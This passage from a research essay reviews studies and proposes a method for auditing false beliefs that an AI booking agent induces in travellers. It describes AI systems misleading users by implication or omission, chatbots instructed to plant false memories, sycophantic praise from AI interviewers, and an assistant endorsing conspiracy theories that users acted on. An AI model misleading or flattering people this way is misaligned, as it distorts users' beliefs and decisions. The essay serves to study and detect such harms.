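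This is some evidence against a large effect of reflection. But everyone, including those who gave their rating early, had already explained why they found the theory convincing. The experiment therefore tested the effect of elaborating on those reasons, and being asked for them in the first place may have a larger effect.

The same researchers found that the AI persuaded people mostly by using facts. Belief fell by 10.9 points after a conversation with an AI that used facts and arguments, but by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade people without them. In a second experiment, it fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. An interviewer who supplies no facts and doesn't argue should therefore change people's beliefs much less than one who mentions what the fare conditions are.

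Language models may bring up facts without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had no instructions to take a side. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. People who talked to the model moved 0.37 points further towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale than the control group did. In 73% of the conversations, the model introduced facts, examples or talking points that the person hadn't mentioned.

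In the control group, answers before and after were almost the same (a correlation of 0.94), so just saying what they thought didn't change people's minds much. The model in this experiment was a conversation partner, and a strict interviewing prompt would probably have made it less talkative. Still, Wuttke and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o for their typed interviews in Germany. An auditor should search the transcripts for anything the interviewer told people about the ticket.

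In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations with a model hardly changed people's opinions, but the model's stated position moved 1.2 points on a five-point scale, towards the opposite stance.

### When is a changed view a better one?

If an interview changes someone's mind, the new view may be better than the old one, but for political opinions it is hard to say what "better" means. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing the change with how opinions change in a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views and give them balanced information. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as this process, Hewitt and colleagues count that in the model's favour.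 This avoids having to agree beforehand on which opinion is right.

In one study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Three quarters discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. On average, those who discussed the proposals changed their views in similar directions to the poll participants, and those who talked about travel did not.

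But the deliberative polls had also brought people's views closer together, and the conversations with models didn't. In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the conversations, the gap stayed about the same and individual views became slightly more spread out, although this increase was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues think the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than political opponents would have. They also warn that people can move in the same direction for different reasons.

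By this standard, there isn't much reason to think the Americans interviewed about immigration and tariffs ended up with better views. Unlike a deliberative poll, an interviewer who follows the rules doesn't provide new information or people who disagree, so respondents have only their own considerations to work with. The interview could still help someone who had overlooked an obvious point, but it could also just make people better at defending what they already thought.

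The fare conditions determine whether the flexible ticket gives a refund or a credit. If the interview leads a traveller to change their answer from "I'd get a refund" to "It's probably a credit", their belief has become more accurate. But an auditor who records only the second answer will wrongly conclude that the agent informed the traveller correctly.

### What doubt does to the count

Suppose 20 of 100 travellers bought the ticket wrongly expecting a refund if they cancelled, and the interviewer asks everyone for reasons before recording an answer. While giving reasons, six of the 20 begin to doubt their belief and answer that there is probably no refund, and four people who had never thought about cancelling come to expect one. The audit counts 18 false beliefs, which is close to the true 20, but it misses six people the agent misled and includes four whose belief first appeared in the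 interview. If the auditor then examines the agent's messages to those 18 people to see what went wrong, four of the conversations will be irrelevant.

The count becomes less accurate if the auditor includes only false beliefs that people hold confidently, as Pasek and colleagues did in their surveys about the Affordable Care Act. If a traveller wrongly expects a refund, and their confidence drops from 90% to 60% while they explain that belief, they still hold it but may no longer be confident enough to be counted.

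Questioning probably weakens some false beliefs more than others. If an agent wrote "You will get a full refund", the traveller can quote that when asked "What makes you think so?" and will stay just as sure. If the agent only wrote "flexible", the traveller has to justify expecting a refund with a single vague word, and may notice how weak that is. An audit that asks for reasons first would then catch an agent that lies outright, but understate how much an agent misleads people by implication. Interviews are needed more for the second kind of agent, because an auditor could find an outright lie just by reading the agent's messages.

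### The first answer or the considered one?

An auditor can avoid some of this by recording an answer before asking for reasons. But if the traveller says "refund" at first and "credit" three questions later, the auditor still has to decide which answer to count. Austin and colleagues face the same problem with political attitudes, and say researchers have no clear answer about which attitude is the "true" one.

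There is a reasonable case for using the considered answer. People say things off the top of their heads that they wouldn't stand by, and Graham's results suggest that many wrong survey answers are guesses of this kind, even when people claim to be certain. It seems unfair to blame an agent for a remark that the traveller takes back as soon as someone asks about it. People also tend to think harder when something is at stake. A traveller whose trip falls through will probably look up the conditions before counting on the money, so a belief they would give up when simply asked "why?" may not do much harm.

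One argument for using the first answer is that the traveller had already paid before anyone asked "What makes you think so?" If they paid extra because they expected a refund, later doubts don't undo that. The first answer is also a better guide to what other customers think, since most of them will never be interviewed and will go on believing whatever the agent led them to believe.

Besides, a traveller who has to list reasons for expecting a refund may reach a different conclusion from one who has to list doubts, even though both have reflected on the question. If the auditor counts considered answers, the result depends partly on which kind of reflection the interviewer encouraged.

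For an audit of what an agent made people believe when they bought something, I think the case for the first answer is stronger.

However, some travellers work out even their first answer on the spot, so it isn't a perfect record of that moment. The auditor can compare it with what the traveller did, such as paying extra because the trip was uncertain.

Later answers are still useful, as long as the auditor distinguishes a clarification from a change of mind. If the traveller says "I'd get it back" and then explains "as a credit, I mean", the first answer was badly put, and the auditor should correct the record. If the traveller says "Hmm, maybe it's only a credit", the auditor should keep the first answer and note that the belief weakened easily. The interviewer could ask "Is that what you thought when you booked?" to tell the two apart, although people who have just changed their minds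 may misremember what they thought before. To find out how often the questions change people's minds, the auditor needs a comparison group that isn't asked them.

The considered answer matters more if the traveller still has a decision to make. If they can exchange the ticket for free until the end of the week, their belief after the interview will determine whether they do.

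## Can the interviewer lead or anchor the respondent?

A neutral question can make a traveller doubt a belief or form a new one, but an interviewer who words a question badly can also suggest what to believe. Suppose the interviewer asks, "When the agent told you the ticket was refundable, did you check the conditions?" The agent only wrote "flexible", so the question takes a false claim for granted, which is called a false presupposition. The traveller accepts that claim whether they answer "Yes" or "No, I didn't check". To reject it, they would have to contradict the interviewer about a message they may only half remember. If they don't correct it, they may later remember the agent promising a refund.

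### False memories of a robbery

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied the effect of such questions on eyewitnesses since the 1970s. She was also one of the researchers when Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether an AI interviewer makes the effect stronger. They showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups:

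- a control group, which went straight on without an interview
- a questionnaire with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading
- a scripted chatbot that asked the same 25 questions and did not comment on the answers
- a generative chatbot that asked the same questions, with GPT-4 commenting on the answers

One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about what they had seen, on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory each time someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. A week later, the 194 people who came back answered the same questions again.

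| Share of the five false details that people "remembered" | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questionnaire | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Much of the effect came from the misleading questions themselves, which doubled the share of false memories in the questionnaire group, where no language model was used. The share was slightly higher with the scripted chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's comments then added almost 10 percentage points, a statistically significant increase.

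When one participant agreed about the camera, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. Another participant wasn't sure whether any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records but that a tattoo was easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one.

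The researchers instructed GPT-4 to describe the false answers as "in line with the evidence" and to tell people who contradicted them that most others disagreed. They also introduced it as a police chatbot, so participants had reason to think it knew the facts. The experiment therefore shows how strongly an AI interviewer can affect memory when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often an interviewer with neutral instructions would do the same.

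The results a week later are also less clear than they look. The false memories induced by the generative chatbot lasted, but false memories also nearly doubled in the control group, which nobody had interviewed. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with what they had since imagined or heard about. For the control group, the most likely source is the researchers' own memory test, which asked about details such as the tattoo. The difference between the generative chatbot and the questionnaire also shrank, from about 15 points to less than 8.

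The researchers also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after using the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). However, every false memory scored at least 1, so the average could only be 0.48 if it included people without false memories as zeros. The confidence score therefore partly reflects how many false memories people had.

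In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The AI was either honest or mixed false points in with true ones. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary. However, each group had only 36 people, and the effect of the misleading summary was too small to rule out chance, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered fewer true points and were the least confident in their memories overall.

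This chatbot, too, had instructions to mislead, and it discussed an article instead of asking questions as an interviewer would. But a mixture of true and false statements is closer to what an interviewer could produce by accident, for example by describing the fare rules correctly except for one detail.

An auditor can check the agent's messages to see whether it ever promised a refund. The traveller's belief about what will happen after cancelling is harder to check, because there is no record of it from before the interview.

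### Why people say yes

An interviewer can also suggest an answer openly, for example by asking, "I suppose they'd refund you if you fell ill?" People tend to agree with whatever is suggested to them, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. They may do so to be polite, to finish the interview sooner, or because they assume the interviewer knows more than they do. If the interviewer had asked, "I suppose you'd lose the money if you fell ill?", some of the same travellers would probably have agreed.

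A leading suggestion is harder to notice when it looks like a summary. Suppose a traveller says "I'd be covered", and the interviewer replies, "So you'd get a full refund. Have I understood you correctly?" "Covered" could mean a refund, a credit or travel insurance. The interviewer has picked one meaning, which the traveller must now correct or accept.

Checking a summary with the respondent is normally good practice. Before their much larger German study, Wuttke and colleagues had GPT-4 interview university students about politics. They prompted it to occasionally restate answers, mainly in the respondent's own words, and then ask whether it had understood correctly. In an example they published, a respondent said that Western democracies were less corrupt than other countries and mentioned the recent election in Russia. The model's summary contrasted this with "less transparent elections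 elsewhere", although the respondent hadn't mentioned transparency. The model then asked its next question without checking whether the summary was right.

Asking respondents to confirm an interpretation may not help much either, judging by NORC's chatbot experiment. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, published in a journal in August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 1,800 participants to three versions of a web survey. In one, a chatbot based on GPT-3 categorised people's open answers during the conversation and checked the category with them. For example, it said that it had interpreted an answer as being about inflation and asked, "Is that correct?" If the respondent said no, or the chatbot hadn't found a category, it offered a list to choose from. Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question, using the same list.

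| What the chatbot categorised | Respondents who confirmed its category | Cases where most human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents almost always confirmed the chatbot's categories, even for questions where the coders thought it was often wrong. For news sources, respondents confirmed 93 of every 100 categories, while the coders agreed with 61. If the coders were right and their sample was typical, respondents confirmed at least 32 wrong categories out of every 100.

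Acquiescence can turn a model's mistake into a recorded answer. Suppose someone says they get their news "mostly on my phone", and the chatbot wrongly takes this to mean Facebook and asks them to confirm it. The respondent does sometimes see news there, so they say yes. "Facebook" is then recorded with the respondent's apparent approval, and a researcher has less reason to question it than if the model had categorised the answer on its own.

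The coders could also have been wrong, since they had only the text, while the respondents knew what they meant. Someone whose answer was too vague for a coder might honestly recognise the chatbot's category as the right one. But the researchers found another sign of acquiescence in how rarely respondents chose "None of the above". They did so less than 5% of the time, while human coders put 10% to 40% of answers there, depending on the question. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by having the chatbot propose a clearly wrong category to a few respondents and recording how many agreed.

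The mistakes did little harm to the overall results. Category frequencies in the confirmed answers correlated strongly with those in the other versions of the survey, at 0.75 to 0.88. When respondents rejected a category, they often chose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. Confusion between similar categories is reassuring in a survey about the economy but less so in a belief audit, where "refund" and "credit" would also be similar. If the interviewer mixes them up and the traveller says yes, the audit will be wrong about the one fact it was meant to find.

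### A figure mentioned first

A number in a question can influence the answer even when the interviewer doesn't suggest that it's correct. Suppose the interviewer asks a traveller, "Are you more or less than 80% sure that you'd get your money back?" and then, "How sure are you exactly?" The traveller's estimate will probably be higher than if the interviewer had mentioned 20%.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

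Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people start from the number they are given and don't adjust far enough. Later researchers added that considering a number brings to mind things that fit it, such as an earlier refund when the number is high.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to measure the strength of the effect in 1995. Researchers give one group a high figure and another a low one, and compare how far apart the two groups' estimates are with how far apart the figures were:

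$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median after high figure} - \text{median after low figure}}{\text{high figure} - \text{low figure}}$$

An index of 0 means that the figures made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates ended up as far apart as the figures. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Now suppose that travellers first asked about 80% give a median credence of 62% in a refund, and those first asked about 20% give 38%. The index is

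$$\frac{62 - 38}{80 - 20} = 0.4$$

An effect of this size could decide an audit's result. If the auditor counts everyone with a credence above 50% as expecting a refund, more than half of the first group has a false belief but less than half of the second does, even though the agent sent both groups the same messages.

The index doesn't show what the travellers would have answered without a figure. Suppose a third group is given no figure. If its median answer is 40%, then mentioning 20% had little effect and mentioning 80% raised the median by 22 points. If its median is 50%, the two figures shifted the median by equal amounts in opposite directions. An auditor who knows only the index can't tell which case applies, and so can't correct the answers.

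An interviewer could easily mention a figure without meaning to influence anyone. It might explain the scale by saying, "For example, 80 would mean you're fairly sure", or confirm that the ticket cost £240 before asking how much the traveller would get back. If an AI interviewer makes up a different example for each traveller, some of the errors cancel out in the average, but individual answers become harder to compare. If it always uses 80, answers across the whole audit may be too high.

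It is hard to say how strong anchoring would be in an AI interview. An interviewer's figure might have more influence than the wheel's number, which was obviously random, because people may take the figure as a hint. But few people knew even roughly what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, whereas some travellers will know exactly what their ticket allows, and a figure should hardly affect them.

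### Questioning only the odd answers

An interviewer can also distort the results by asking only some respondents follow-up questions. Suppose "flexible" tickets usually come with a credit, and the model has this information. When a traveller says "I'd get a credit", it replies "Thank you" and moves on. When another says "I'd get a refund", it asks, "Oh, what makes you think that?" The wording is neutral, but only people with the wrong answer get the question, and some will take it as a sign that they are wrong.

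Suppose 40 of 100 travellers say they expect a refund and 60 say a credit, and one person in ten changes their answer when questioned. If the interviewer questions only the 40, four of them switch to "credit" and the auditor records 36 false beliefs. Six of the 60 might have switched to "refund" if the interviewer had questioned them too. The auditor also never finds out which of the 60 were guessing.

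Instructions for AI interviewers can encourage this. In their study with students, Wuttke and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask a follow-up question whenever an answer was surprising, unexpected or unclear. This makes sense when the researcher wants to understand unusual opinions. But when a question has a correct answer, a well-informed model given this instruction will probably follow up on false answers more often than true ones.

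Some systems deliberately adapt to the respondent's knowledge. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, describe an interviewer that estimates after each answer whether a person is a novice, an expert or something in between, partly from whether their factual claims are correct. It then adjusts the next question to match. The system adjusted its questions consistently in interviews with 246 people about using language models at work. On a scale from 1 (simple descriptive questions) to 4 (questions that required evaluation or applying knowledge), the questions averaged 1.4 for novices and 3.6 for experts.

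Participants found the questions relevant, and someone who has never used a language model can't say much about its technical limits. But in a belief audit, the same design could reveal the answer. The interviewer might ask a traveller who expects a credit, "Why do you think airlines offer credits instead of refunds?", which confirms their belief. A traveller who expects a refund might get "Can you tell me about a time you cancelled a trip?" The two would then have different interviews because of the belief the auditor wants to measure.

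### Praise and agreement

An interviewer can influence people just by how it reacts to their answers. Suppose it says "Exactly, well spotted" when one traveller mentions a credit, but only "I see" when another mentions a refund. The second traveller may wonder what they got wrong.

Language models also tend to agree with users, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. A sycophantic interviewer would say "That makes sense" to both travellers. This wouldn't favour either answer, but it could make people more certain of whatever they said first. If a traveller guesses "refund", hears that this makes sense, and then says they are 90% sure, an audit that counts only confident errors will count the guess. Chan and colleagues consider sycophancy an important factor in confidence in false memories, but they had told their chatbot to agree with false answers, so their experiment can't show whether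 a model would do it unprompted.

In a study with students, Wuttke and colleagues told their GPT-4 interviewer not to judge answers or take a position on whether they were right. It still did so occasionally, usually to encourage the respondent, for example by calling someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". One student who watched an interview wrote that the AI didn't seem neutral and added points to the respondent's argument.

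The human interviewers had the same instructions as the AI, and two research assistants checked everything the AI and the humans said. The AI accounted for 67% of the times an interviewer judged an answer, while the humans accounted for 75% of the times an interviewer suggested one. There were only five AI interviews and six human ones, so per interview, the AI judged answers about 2.4 times as often as the humans did, and the humans suggested answers about 2.5 times as often as the AI did.

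This suggests that an AI interviewer told to be neutral may be more likely than a person to flatter respondents and less likely to put words in their mouths. But eleven interviews are very few, and the human interviewers were students who had just had a ten-minute introduction to interviewing. The study also didn't measure whether praise changed respondents' later answers. A traveller who is told that their expectation of a refund is "insightful" would probably take that as agreement, although praising an answer isn't quite the same as agreeing with it.

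### How often do AI interviewers ask leading questions?

*SparkMe* (2026) counted leading questions in a larger set of transcripts, from interviews with 70 professionals about AI at work. Two AI interviewers were compared, SparkMe and an older system called MimiTalk. A language model rated each question from 1 to 3, with lower ratings for questions that introduced new content, took something for granted or judged an answer. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest rating. The averages were about 2.96 and 2.97, so at most about one question in 25 was rated as having even a milder problem.

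That rate is low, but the count depends on how strict the rating model was. Several of the flagged questions seem fairly harmless for a study of opinions. In one, MimiTalk asked about a recent time when an AI chat tool had helped with a tricky problem, which assumes there was one. In another, SparkMe said it was "great to hear" that someone's experiences with AI had been positive, then asked whether AI had made their skills more or less valuable. Similar wording would be worse in a belief audit. A traveller might be discouraged from saying no if the interviewer said, "It's great to hear that the agent was helpful. Did it explain the ticket clearly?"

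Five experts who read 20 of the transcripts rated SparkMe, the more active interviewer, higher than MimiTalk for following up on answers and probing for detail. But they found that some of SparkMe's questions were long, had several parts or framed the subject heavily, while MimiTalk's were generally shorter and more neutral. They also rated SparkMe lower for letting respondents tell their own story, at 3.75 out of 5 against 4.20, though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison included no human interviewers.

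Researchers who study how to question children have compared AI and human interviewers, because leading questions can ruin a child's testimony. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 never to ask leading questions and had it interview simulated children for up to ten minutes each. It asked an average of 17.7 questions of types that experts advise against, compared with 6.8 for psychologists and police officers. It also asked fewer than half as many recommended questions as they did.

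GPT-4's 17.7 discouraged questions per interview include repeated questions and ordinary yes-or-no questions such as "Did you play with dad?" as well as leading ones. Software classified GPT-4's questions, while people classified the human interviewers' questions. Human coders agreed with only 76.5% of a sample of the software's decisions. Two thirds of the professionals had received feedback on their questioning.

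GPT-4 did much better when it only had to write the next question for excerpts from written interviews. Open invitations to tell more made up 67.8% of its questions, compared with 5.4% of psychologists' questions. It offered a choice of answers in 3.7% of cases, while psychologists did so in 31.4%. So an auditor can't assume that a model that writes good questions in a test will avoid bad ones in a conversation.

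The AI did better in interviews with real children. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed a video to 78 children aged six to eight. For about half of the children, ChatGPT wrote the questions and a researcher read them out. Untrained people interviewed the rest. The share of questions of a recommended type was about the same in both groups. ChatGPT's questions elicited less false information in total but not per question, so it probably did better because it asked fewer questions.

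For systems that mostly read out fixed questions, the problem may be smaller still. Tirumala and colleagues note that none of three studies of AI voice interviewers reported the AI inventing questions or answer choices. But the researchers may not have looked for such mistakes, and Tirumala and colleagues also cite research in which different prompts greatly changed how an interviewer behaved. Auditors therefore need to count leading questions in their own transcripts, and a low average may not be good enough. If an interviewer asks 30 neutral questions and one leading one, the rate is only about 3%, but the leading one may be about the very belief being audited, such as "So they'd refund you?"

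## How would an interview detect a false belief that an agent induced?

Nobody appears to have published a belief audit that used an AI interviewer. The closest thing is a proposal in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do about matters such as their health, job and relationships. The researchers found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but they couldn't tell from the transcripts whether it had changed anyone's mind. They suggest using Anthropic Interviewer to follow up with people who have received guidance.

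Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had the same difficulty when they searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They could confirm a distortion only if the user showed it in the same conversation. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still believed the theories. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so an auditor can't rely on complaints. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews and randomised trials for future research.

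What follows is therefore a design. It combines methods that researchers have tested separately, and the figures about travellers are invented.

### Setting up the comparison

The auditor first needs a claim that is definitely true or false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told an AI adviser to argue for one answer to a question, whether or not it was correct, and participants learned the correct answer afterwards. For the flexible ticket, the auditor can check the claim against the fare conditions, but the claim must be worded precisely. "You can get your money back" may be true if the airline cancels the flight. "If you cancel a week before departure, the airline pays the money back to your card" is less ambiguous.

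The auditor then assigns people at random either to the agent or to a plain source, such as a web page that lists the fare conditions. The web page group shows how common the false belief would have been without the agent, though not what any particular traveller would have believed. The two groups start with the same expectations on average, so the auditor doesn't have to ask about refunds before the booking and risk putting people on their guard.

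In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and had them rate true and false statements before and after. Research made people's beliefs more accurate, by about the same amount in both groups. The estimated effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02 (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13).

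To rule out a larger difference, the interval would have to fit inside the range that Luettgau and colleagues had defined beforehand as negligible (−0.05 to 0.05). They count the result as support for no difference because the interval contains that whole range. On these figures, the chatbot could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. An auditor who finds no difference between an agent and a web page should check that the interval fits inside the negligible range before clearing the agent.

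Each participant in that study also left two topics alone, which gave the researchers a second comparison. A belief audit can copy this by asking both groups about something that neither the agent nor the web page covers, such as the airline's policy on lost luggage. If the agent's users do worse on that too, the difference probably comes from the interview or from who took part.

The interviewer should ask everyone in both groups about the flexible ticket, including those who bought something else. Interviewing only the buyers would undo the random assignment, because the agent may talk many people into buying the ticket who would have ignored it on the web page, and those people may rarely read conditions.

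Even then, the auditor learns the effect of sending people to the agent, not the effect of any particular thing it wrote. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain this with a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll throws insults and gets more of them back, so their conversations differ because of who they are. Similarly, a wary traveller asks the booking agent "Is that refundable?" and gets a clear answer, while a trusting one sees only the word "flexible". If false beliefs are more common among people who saw only that word, the word may have caused them, or trusting people may have expected a refund anyway. To find out, the auditor would need the agent to write "flexible" to a random half of its users and "you get a credit if you cancel" to the rest.

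### The order of the questions

The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "Tell me about the flexible ticket. What would happen if your plans changed?" This lets travellers who expect a refund bring it up themselves. After they answer, the interviewer asks what would happen to the money.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes an interview that moved from open to specific questions. The participants had talked to a chatbot called Day, which followed hidden conversational strategies. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during the interview so they could record how participants had originally understood the chatbot before the disclosures changed their accounts.

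The interviewer next asks for a credence. It is better to have travellers divide 100 points between a refund, a credit and nothing than to ask "How likely is a refund?", which singles out one outcome. The list still suggests a credit to anyone who had never thought of one, which is another reason to record the open answer first.

Asking for credences also reveals changes that a yes-or-no question misses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 on average when the AI argued for the theory, but only 7% of people moved 40 points or more. If an agent raised one traveller's credence in a refund from 45% to 60% and another's from 20% to 45%, a yes-or-no question would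 probably detect only the first change, although the second was larger.

After asking each traveller how likely a refund is, the interviewer could ask them to make a choice. Belief in the sense of acceptance, which Starace and colleagues set out, shows in what a person would do differently, and Su and colleagues found that an hour of talk did not help predict people's choices. The traveller could choose between winning £10 if the flexible ticket turns out to be refundable and winning £10 if a coin lands heads. Someone who picks the ticket presumably thinks a refund is more likely than not. Because the prize is the same either way, the choice shouldn't depend on how much the traveller dislikes risk or whether they ever expect to cancel. If a traveller claims to be 90% sure of a refund and then picks the coin, the auditor has a reason to doubt the 90%.

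The interviewer asks where the belief came from only after all this, and corrects it at the end. The correction can work well. In the same experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a second AI conversation rebutted the specific false claims from the first, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

### Knowing what to ask

Knowing what to ask is probably the hardest part of the audit. So far, we have assumed that the auditor already suspects the refund is the problem. But a real agent may sell hundreds of products with dozens of conditions each, and no traveller will answer questions about all of them.

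The interviewer could first read the traveller's conversation with the agent, then ask directly about the word "flexible". But a question like "The agent called your ticket flexible. What did you take that to mean?" suggests to the traveller that something is wrong with the word. The interviewer also can't ask the comparison group that question, because they never talked to the agent.

Dwelling on a suspected misunderstanding can also strengthen it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), researchers had a chatbot discuss people's financial misconceptions with them without trying to correct anything. The chatbot did not challenge the misconceptions unprompted, and the researchers warn that badly designed conversations can entrench them.

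An interviewer that hasn't read the conversation avoids giving away the answer, but it may never uncover the false belief. This is most likely when the agent misled by omission. Suppose the agent correctly tells a traveller that cancelling brings a credit, but doesn't mention that the credit expires after 90 days. The traveller, who doesn't know about the expiry date, tells the interviewer "I'd get a credit". That is correct, so the interviewer moves on.

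Reading the conversation wouldn't help with this unless the interviewer also knew the fare conditions, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) shows how much an auditor can miss by starting from the text. The researchers thought of many plausible misconceptions about coding assistants, but kept only the eight kinds they could reliably recognise from what users typed. They found at least one potential misconception in 450 of the 754 conversations that people had checked. They note that these are inferences, since they had no direct access to users' beliefs.

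An agent can mislead people a fair amount while making few false statements. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without that instruction. But an automated fact-check rated about 6% of the AI's claims as false even with the instruction, so false claims may account for some of the rise.

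When the agent has omitted a fact, it can also be unclear whether the traveller has a false belief at all. Someone who has never thought about an expiry date may have no view on it, and may make up an answer if the interviewer asks "How long is the credit valid?" "When would you use the credit?" is a better question because it doesn't mention expiry. A traveller who replies "Next summer, probably" has a plan that only works if the credit lasts that long.

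One way round the problem is to separate planning from interviewing. A person or a second model reads the agent's conversations alongside the fare conditions and lists the conditions that could cost a traveller money, especially any that the agent left out or worded vaguely. The auditor turns the list into fixed questions. The interviewer sees none of the conversations and puts the same questions to both groups, mixed with questions about things the agent explained well, so that the suspicious ones don't stand out. (Shen and colleagues began their study with distractor questions partly to avoid priming participants.)

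The drawback is that the interviewer can no longer adapt its main questions to what each traveller read. A misunderstanding that isn't on the list can come up only in answer to the opening question. Using the list still seems better than the alternatives, because an auditor who misses some false beliefs in both groups can compare the rest fairly.

### Paying for an honest credence

Travellers have little reason to think hard about whether they are 70% or 90% sure. Economists often deal with this by paying people according to a *scoring rule*, a formula that bases the payment on the probability a person gives a claim and whether the claim turns out to be true.

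The obvious rule would reward travellers for exaggerating their confidence. Under this rule, a traveller's chance of winning a prize equals the credence they gave to whatever turns out to be true. Someone who is 80% sure of a refund would have a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% if they reported 80%, but 80% if they claimed to be certain.

A quadratic rule removes this temptation. If a person reports the credence $q$, they win the prize with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $1-q^2$ if it is false. Let $p$ be what they really believe. By their own estimate, their chance of winning is

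$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Multiplying out the left side gives the right side. The report $q$ appears only in the last term, a square that is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so any report other than $p$ lowers the chance of winning. Someone who is 80% sure has an 84% chance of winning if they report 80%, 83% if they report 70%, and 80% if they report 60% or 100%.

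In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people answer honestly under this rule. Researchers usually can't check that because they don't know what people believe, so Danz and colleagues told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely it was to be red. The prize was $8. They told all the students that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning, but only some students also saw exactly how their chances depended on their report.

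| Reports that differed from the probability students had been given | With details of the reward | Without details |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| Questions where the probability was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |

Among the students who saw the details, the wrong reports were mostly too close to 50%, perhaps because of the numbers on the screen. A student who lowers a report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, while the chance if it is red only falls from 96% to 91%. That can look like a good trade, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by just one percentage point. One student noted that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance helped somewhat, but 32.5% of reports were still wrong.

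*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* finds the same pull towards the middle, but it uses the original data and so isn't independent evidence.

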